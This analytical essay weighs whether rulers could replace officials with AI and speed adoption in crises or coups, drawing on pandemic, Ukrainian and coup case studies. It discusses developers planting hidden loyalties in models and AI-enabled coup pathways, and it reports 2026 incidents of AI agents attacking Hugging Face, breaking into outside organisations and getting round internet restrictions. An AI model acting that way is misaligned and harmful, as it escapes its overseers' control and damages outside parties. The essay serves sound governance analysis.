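The easiest way for a ruler to avoid depending on one vendor is to buy from several. The Pentagon already buys AI models this way, and it divides its main cloud contract among Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Alternatives are harder to find for advanced chips and the machines that make them. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips, and it depends on a single Dutch company, ASML, for the machines that print their finest patterns. But a ruler can stockpile chips, and he needs far fewer to run models than to train new ones.

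A ruler could also nationalise a developer, but then he would have to persuade its engineers to stay. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within days. Their threat was credible because Microsoft had offered them jobs. A ruler could forbid rivals to hire his engineers or make it a crime for them to resign, but frightened engineers may work badly in ways that are hard to detect.

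Rulers can avoid depending on developers by using open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers, as many Chinese local governments do with DeepSeek. The developer can't withdraw a downloaded copy, see how the state uses it or enforce limits on it.

Open-weight models are less capable than the best closed models, which their developers keep on servers they control. In late 2024, Epoch AI estimated that open models lagged by about a year. In October 2025, using a different measure, it estimated an average lag of about three months. Both estimates predate the newest closed models, so the lag in late 2026 may be different. If the length of task that AI can finish doubles every four months, a three-month lag leaves a ruler with a model that can finish tasks about 60% as long as the best model can.

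Like slow purchasing, a developer's refusal to supply a ruler only delays replacing officials with AI, perhaps by a few months to a year. The delay matters more in a contest with a rival who has the best model, such as a cyberwar, than in an office that processes permits.

A ruler who uses an open-weight model still needs people to install it, connect it to the state's records, defend it against intruders and replace failed hardware. The state's own engineers become more important because they take over work that a vendor used to do. The state may also distrust a foreign model, because the developer could have trained in a hidden flaw. The GSA's draft would rule out Chinese models for American agencies whatever they cost.

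AI could eventually do much of this technical work. OpenAI reports that its agents succeed far more often at monitoring training than at writing the underlying code, which suggests that routine supervision will need fewer people before difficult repairs do. Replacing a burnt-out power supply also takes a technician or a capable robot. Once machines can do all of this work, the ruler will no longer need engineers, unless something goes wrong that the software can't recognise. If copies of one model maintain each other, a flaw they all share could persist because nobody is left who can find it.

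### When the supplier wants power for itself

A vendor that can withhold its services from a ruler may also be able to turn them against him. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar take this risk as seriously as a coup by a head of state. The leaders of an AI company could secretly train models to be loyal to them, and those models might then spread through the army and the ministries. A ruler who dismissed his staff because they might disobey would have given the same opportunity to a few people who understand his machines better than he does.

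No such plot has come to light, but suppliers do gain influence over the policies that determine what governments buy from them. In September 2026 Hegseth set up Project Meridian, a panel to recommend future military technology. Its leaders include Musk, who controls Starlink and the company that makes Grok, and Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons maker Anduril. Watchdog groups have sued to open its meetings and records, and on 23 November a judge ordered the Pentagon to preserve its messages, according to International Business Times UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'*. The panel gives suppliers access, but it is not a takeover because it only advises and commands no troops.

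A ruler who worried about his suppliers could ask independent experts to inspect their models for hidden loyalties before he installed them. He could not safely leave the inspection to the suppliers or to an AI they had built, so he would need skilled engineers to do it. Theirs would be the jobs he had most reason to keep human, and they would be among the jobs in which one disloyal person could do the most damage.

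## Can a crisis or a coup bypass the normal timetable?

A government normally needs about a year to buy and approve an AI system, and longer to connect it to government records. A war or pandemic could shorten this, because frightened governments suspend their usual procedures. A ruler who has just seized power may ignore those procedures altogether.

### Why a crisis might bring shortcuts

Vaintrob wants the US government to adopt AI steadily, partly because she thinks moving slowly now makes a rush more likely later. She expects the pressure to automate to keep growing until a conspicuous failure, or an administration that suddenly cares about AI, leads agencies to adopt it in a hurry, with little time for testing and security. By then, she expects agencies to have fewer leading developers to bargain with, and to be buying more capable systems that do more damage when they fail. She adds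 that agencies drop burdensome safeguards when they lack the staff to comply, particularly in crises, when those safeguards are most needed.

Forethought is more concerned with whom AI systems deployed in a hurry would obey. An army facing defeat might accept robots with a badly designed chain of command as the lesser evil, and its leaders could dismiss a warning about coups as speculation. Heads of state could also deploy AI under emergency powers in response to pandemics, natural disasters or political unrest, with little oversight from the legislature or the public.

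Rozenshtein explains why American law might not prevent this. Presidents claim some emergency powers directly from the Constitution, as Lincoln did when he blockaded Southern ports, and get others from statutes, such as the one Franklin Roosevelt used to close every bank in March 1933. Courts usually defer to the president, and more than 40 declared national emergencies remain in force. In the past, emergencies were rare and most ended. Rozenshtein fears that AI will let foreign attackers threaten the country continually, which would justify permanent emergency powers. In his example, an adversary uses AI to attack the power grid, and within hours the president orders AI surveillance of network traffic and financial transactions, which continues after the crisis passes in 48 hours.

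Courts don't always defer. In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled against him within two months. But *Boumediene v. Bush* (2008), another of Rozenshtein's exceptions, came more than six years after the first prisoners arrived at Guantánamo Bay. It upheld the prisoners' right to challenge their detention. Reassembling an agency's staff after six years would be much harder than returning a steel mill to its owners after two months.

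### What the pandemic sped up

On 20 March 2020 the British government announced that it would pay the wages of employees whose work had stopped. Employers could claim from 20 April, ahead of schedule (National Audit Office, *Implementing employment support schemes in response to the COVID-19 pandemic*, 2020). A scheme for the self-employed opened on 13 May, two weeks early. By the time both schemes closed in September 2021, they had supported 14.6 million jobs and self-employed people and cost £96.9 billion (National Audit Office, *Delivery of employment support schemes in response to the Covid-19 pandemic*, 2022). Officials had too little time to prepare the documents that normally justify spending on this scale.

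The tax authority could support wages quickly because it already held payroll records. Urgency helped less where the records were poor. The government considered extending support to more of the self-employed people it had left out, but rejected most of the changes because officials couldn't verify the data and feared fraud.

The tax authority later estimated that it had paid out £4.5 billion, or 4.6% of the total, through error and fraud. In April 2021 it raised the number of staff looking for fraud in the pandemic schemes from about 600 to 1,000. A year later, it therefore still needed people to do some of the checking that the emergency had displaced.

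American states found it harder to pay people. On 27 March 2020 Congress created three temporary unemployment programmes, and 53 of the 59 states and territories signed up within two days. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *COVID-19* (2021) reports how long they took, on average, to make a first payment:

- 25 days for a flat $600 a week on top of other benefits
- 38 days for benefits for the self-employed and others whom unemployment insurance didn't normally cover
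- 50 days for up to 13 extra weeks of benefits for people who had used up their entitlement

The time ranged from three to 111 days. States that had finished modernising their computer systems started the programme for the self-employed eight days sooner, and the 13-week extension 15 days sooner, than states still planning to modernise.

New claims rose to ten times their previous level within three weeks. In 12 states that the auditors examined closely, the average unemployment agency had employed 816 people. By July 2020 it had 1,539 employees and 1,444 contract staff, about 3.7 times as many people. Agencies also saved labour by skipping checks, as Vaintrob would expect. Two-fifths of the states didn't carry out all the required comparisons of claims with wage, hiring and immigration records. The auditors estimated that, of the $392 billion spent, at least $39.2 billion in improper payments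 might go undetected. They assumed an error rate of 10%, close to the rate before the pandemic, so the true figure may be much higher.

Hiring did not restore normal service quickly. The Department of Labor's Office of Inspector General later found in an audit that six states had paid 70% of initial claims within 21 days between April 2020 and September 2021, below the usual standard of 87%.

British purchasing also sped up. By the end of July 2020, the government had awarded more than 8,600 contracts worth £18 billion in response to the pandemic, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into government procurement during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020). It awarded £10.5 billion of this without competition, which the law allows only in cases of extreme urgency that the buyer couldn't have foreseen. In *The government must clean up its act on coronavirus contracts*, the Institute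 for Government, a London think tank, criticises departments for abandoning normal practice when they should have used the exemption only where necessary.

Hallett (2026), the judge who chairs Britain's public inquiry into the pandemic, found in *Module 5 Report* that officials obtained protective equipment at the speed and scale the crisis demanded, but wasted almost £10 billion of the £14.9 billion they spent on it. Buyers could not easily find out how much equipment hospitals held or used, and the government had too few officials trained in emergency purchasing. It also set up a "High Priority Lane" that tended to favour suppliers with connections to the government, although Hallett found no evidence of corruption by ministers or officials. In an emergency, a government can suspend competition for contracts in a day, but it then loses the protection against favouritism that competition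 provides.

The government was much slower to produce a working contact-tracing app. It began a trial on the Isle of Wight on 5 May 2020. Health Business, a trade magazine, reports that the app recognised 75% of Android phones but only 4% of Apple phones. On 15 June the officials in charge told ministers that a version using Apple and Google's software interface detected almost every contact, but that neither version was ready for the whole country (Gould and Bailie, *NHS COVID 19 App*, 2020). The government switched to the Apple and Google approach three days later, but the app didn't reach England and Wales until 24 September. Contact tracing had already started on 28 May with 25,000 human tracers, according to ITV News' *Timeline* (2020).

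Some procedures continued during the Covid-19 pandemic even though people were dying. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on how institutions might cope with very fast technological change, notes that advisers to the American drug regulator met to consider Pfizer's vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. It suggests that a rule requiring 15 days' public notice may have been partly to blame. The rule could explain only about half of the wait, and the regulator also needed time to examine the data.

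The AI of 2020 could not have done a caseworker's job, so the pandemic is poor evidence of how many people a government could replace in a crisis today. It is better evidence of which steps speed up in a crisis. Governments signed agreements and waived competitive bidding within days, but they took weeks or months to change software, and they hired people to handle much of the extra work.

Governments also ended many of the emergency measures. Britain closed its furlough scheme after 18 months and its Covid app in 2023. The surveillance system Rozenshtein describes would be different because a ruler would gain from keeping it, whereas furlough cost the treasury billions every month.

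### Ukraine's drones

Ukraine has been under martial law since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. Its army at first relied heavily on volunteers and imported drones. In April 2023 the government launched Brave1, which funds and tests military technology, and it also simplified approval of new models. In December 2023 President Volodymyr Zelensky promised to produce a million drones the following year, and by the government's count the armed forces received more than a million in 2024. The defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones in 2025. By then the number of Ukrainian manufacturers had grown from a handful to several hundred.

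A government that feared defeat built a mass drone industry in about two years, while a peacetime ministry might have completed one or two tenders in that time. This counts against the sceptics' view that slow purchasing will hold back armies.

Few of the drones could work without a pilot. Estimates for 2024 suggest that about 10,000 of nearly two million, or 0.5%, used AI for guidance. Drones do some of the work of artillery and scouts, so they may let fewer soldiers hold a stretch of the front. But the army was still short of soldiers, so in April 2024 Ukraine lowered the minimum age for mobilisation from 27 to 25.

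Martial law also couldn't end Ukrainian drone manufacturers' dependence on Chinese motors, cameras and electronics, and China tightened its controls on drone exports in September 2023.

Forethought's fear that war weakens scrutiny was partly justified in Ukraine, but people outside the government were still able to restore it. On 22 July 2025 parliament stripped the country's anti-corruption agencies of their independence, then restored it nine days later after street protests and pressure from the European Union. Two days after that, the agencies accused a member of parliament, local officials and members of the National Guard of inflating contracts for drones and jamming equipment in return for kickbacks of up to 30%.

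### What can a ruler waive by order?

Approvals and job protections come from rules, which someone with enough authority can suspend. But a ruler can't make old records accurate by decree, or get robots before a factory has made them. The times in the table are rough estimates based on the American, British and Ukrainian cases, and they assume that the ruler controls the executive.

| Friction | Can an order waive it? | How soon? | What remains |
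|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable software | No, but he can order its use anyway | Same day, if he accepts the errors | Wrong decisions, and a need for people to correct the worst |
| Manipulation by opponents | No | Months or years of defensive work | New kinds of attack |
| Departmental rules on human judgment | Yes | Days to weeks | Soldiers' and officials' duty to refuse unlawful orders |
| Statutes requiring a human decision | Only with emergency powers or a friendly legislature | Days to months | Lawsuits, if the courts are independent |
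| Budgets and tenders | Mostly | Days to weeks | Waste, favouritism and limits on what suppliers can deliver |
| Security approval | Mostly, if an official accepts the risk | Days to weeks | The security flaws themselves |
| Poor data and outdated systems | No | Months to years | Missing or false records |
| Connecting AI and reorganising the work | No | Weeks to many months | Dependence on staff who know how the work is done |
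| Dismissal rules and union contracts | Mostly | Days to months | Lawsuits, lost knowledge and undone work |
| Quiet resistance by staff | No, he can only punish what he detects | Uncertain | Resistance that he hasn't detected |
| A vendor's refusal | Partly, by compelling the vendor or replacing it | Hours to months | Dependence on other suppliers |
| Shortages of chips, drones and robots | No, he can only seize existing stock | Months to years | Foreign suppliers and factory capacity |
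| Doubts about whether the machines will obey | No | As long as testing takes | The risk of a fault that the tests missed |

Suppose a claims office needs 12 months to buy and approve AI software, then nine months to connect it to its records. An emergency order that removes the first step would cut the wait from 21 months to nine. But if the office has already connected the software and run it alongside its caseworkers, an order could put the software in charge the same day. So the time a crisis saves depends on how much of the connecting and testing the state has already done.

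This complicates Vaintrob's advice. Steady adoption gives agencies time to test systems carefully, but it also completes the work that would otherwise slow a ruler who wanted to misuse them. She recommends that agencies ensure qualified staff can step in if automated systems fail. Those staff would limit the harm from a breakdown and, if they were willing to refuse orders, from a misuse of power.

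### A coup leaves no time to install anything

In Madagascar in 2025, soldiers from the CAPSAT unit called for disobedience, and their colonel seized power three days later. Other coups have succeeded within hours. Even with every approval waived, a plotter could not connect a new system to an army's weapons that quickly, so he could use only what was already installed. In most armies in late 2026, that means software that analyses, advises or finds targets, and drones that people fly. These might help him plan the coup or track his opponents, but he would still need soldiers to occupy the palace.

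Forethought describes four ways to stage a coup with military AI, and three of them require the army to have already deployed autonomous systems widely. In these three, a head of state could give orders to machines designed to obey him, a developer could activate a loyalty hidden in them, or a hacker could hijack them. A hijacker skips purchasing, approval and integration because the army has already completed all three. He might need months to find flaws in the systems, but the attack could be over in minutes.

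In the fourth, a plotter secretly builds his own force. Raising a private army today takes many people and a long time, so someone would notice. Forethought argues that one AI project with a large lead could do more military research in months than the rest of the world does in a decade, and that automated factories could then build the weapons without human workers who might talk. A head of state could disguise weapons purchases as equipment for a personal guard. The head of a dominant AI company could build robots and factories for ordinary business, then convert them to military use when the government tried to break up the company.

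Ukraine's experience suggests limits on how far a secret build-up could go with present technology. Its drone industry took about two years to reach a million drones a year, with state money and no need to hide the factories. But a plotter needs far fewer drones. In June 2025 Ukraine's security service attacked Russian air bases with 117 drones smuggled into Russia in lorries, after keeping the plan secret for about 18 months. Zelensky said each drone had its own pilot, so a plotter with 117 autonomous drones would have needed over a hundred fewer accomplices. The plotter might kill a cabinet with them, but would still have to persuade or force the army to accept him.

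Elected leaders can also take power gradually by removing the checks on it one at a time. Forethought calls this backsliding and says that in extreme cases it ends in an executive coup. Because backsliding can take years, a president may have time to buy AI through the ordinary process and not need to bypass the normal timetable.

### Can AI help a ruler hold on to power?

The weeks after a coup can decide whether it lasts. In March 1920, rebel troops occupied Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp as chancellor. The elected government fled and called a general strike, senior officials refused to cooperate, and the central bank would not give Kapp money. He gave up after four days. To survive, he would have had to replace the officials and bankers in less than a week. In 2020, American states took an average of 25 days just to add a flat sum to existing benefits, even though their staff were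 cooperating.

A ruler who can tolerate disorder has more time to replace workers who strike. After Myanmar's army seized power in February 2021, huge numbers of doctors, teachers, railway workers and bank staff refused to work. Public services broke down and resistance grew into a civil war, but the generals still held the capital years later. Over months or years, automation could help such a regime depend less on the strikers.

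In its first days, a new regime would find it easiest to use AI that needs no connection to the state's records. It could run a downloaded model on seized emails to find likely opponents. Rozenshtein recounts that in 2025 DOGE used an AI model to classify federal employees' replies to an email about their future, and he points out that the same technology works on any official message. Screening messages this way would not replace officials, but it could frighten many of them into obeying.

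Regular payments would probably come next, because much of the software that makes them already runs with little daily attention. A regime could keep paying the same people the same amounts for some weeks. It would need staff again to change who was paid or fix anything that broke. Over the following months, it could connect AI to more records without unions or hostile courts getting in the way. It would still face the other obstacles in the table, and some of the people who understood the old systems would be on strike or in prison.

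The greatest danger may be an emergency followed by a coup. A government could install autonomous guards during a war and keep them when it ended. A later ruler who wanted to stay in office would not need to waive any rules to install them, because they would already be in place.

### When AI causes the crisis

A crisis can also slow automation, especially if AI caused it. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused for two weeks some of the training that prepares its latest models for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into outside organisations during badly configured tests, then stopped external cybersecurity evaluations and suspended its riskier training for several weeks. In September, when another OpenAI agent got round restrictions on its internet access, the company announced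 a wider pause covering its most capable models. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October.

These pauses were short, and OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by late November. They had little visible effect on American agencies, which received GPT-5.6 only weeks after the July attack. A pause in training delays the next model, but an agency can keep installing models it has already approved.

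An AI failure inside government might cause longer delays, as when Michigan brought people back to check its fraud findings. If a robot guard killed bystanders, an army might withdraw every robot of that kind, and a legislature might forbid their return.

Governments would probably react differently if a foreign power had caused the crisis. Officials have reason to stop using their own machines when those fail, but to deploy more when a rival's machines attack, as in Rozenshtein's example of the power grid. In 2026 the agents belonged to the companies themselves, so the pauses are weak evidence of how a government would behave under attack.

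### Signs that a state is preparing to bypass the timetable

New waiver powers are the easiest sign to observe, and the United States already has some. The Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board and the chief AI officer at the Department of Homeland Security, for example, both have them. But these powers affect only the approvals, which a determined president could suspend anyway.

Efforts to remove obstacles that nobody can waive would be stronger evidence. A state might connect AI to police, payroll or weapons systems well before announcing any use for the connection, or stockpile robots and chips. It might also hold exercises in which the software ran a function without the usual staff. A successful exercise would be the clearest evidence that staff could no longer block the state by refusing to cooperate, because it would show that the state could manage without them.

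A responsible government would make some of the same preparations as a ruler planning a coup. Vaintrob recommends preparing tools that agencies could deploy quickly in a crisis, standard procedures for rapid adoption, and teams of outside experts on standby. An observer could tell the two apart by asking whether auditors and legislators can inspect the plans, whether the emergency powers expire unless a new vote renews them, and whether several people must agree before the machines can use force. It would also matter whether the agency kept its trained staff, since a responsible government would need people who can take over from the software in a breakdown and a ruler planning a coup would want to be rid of them.
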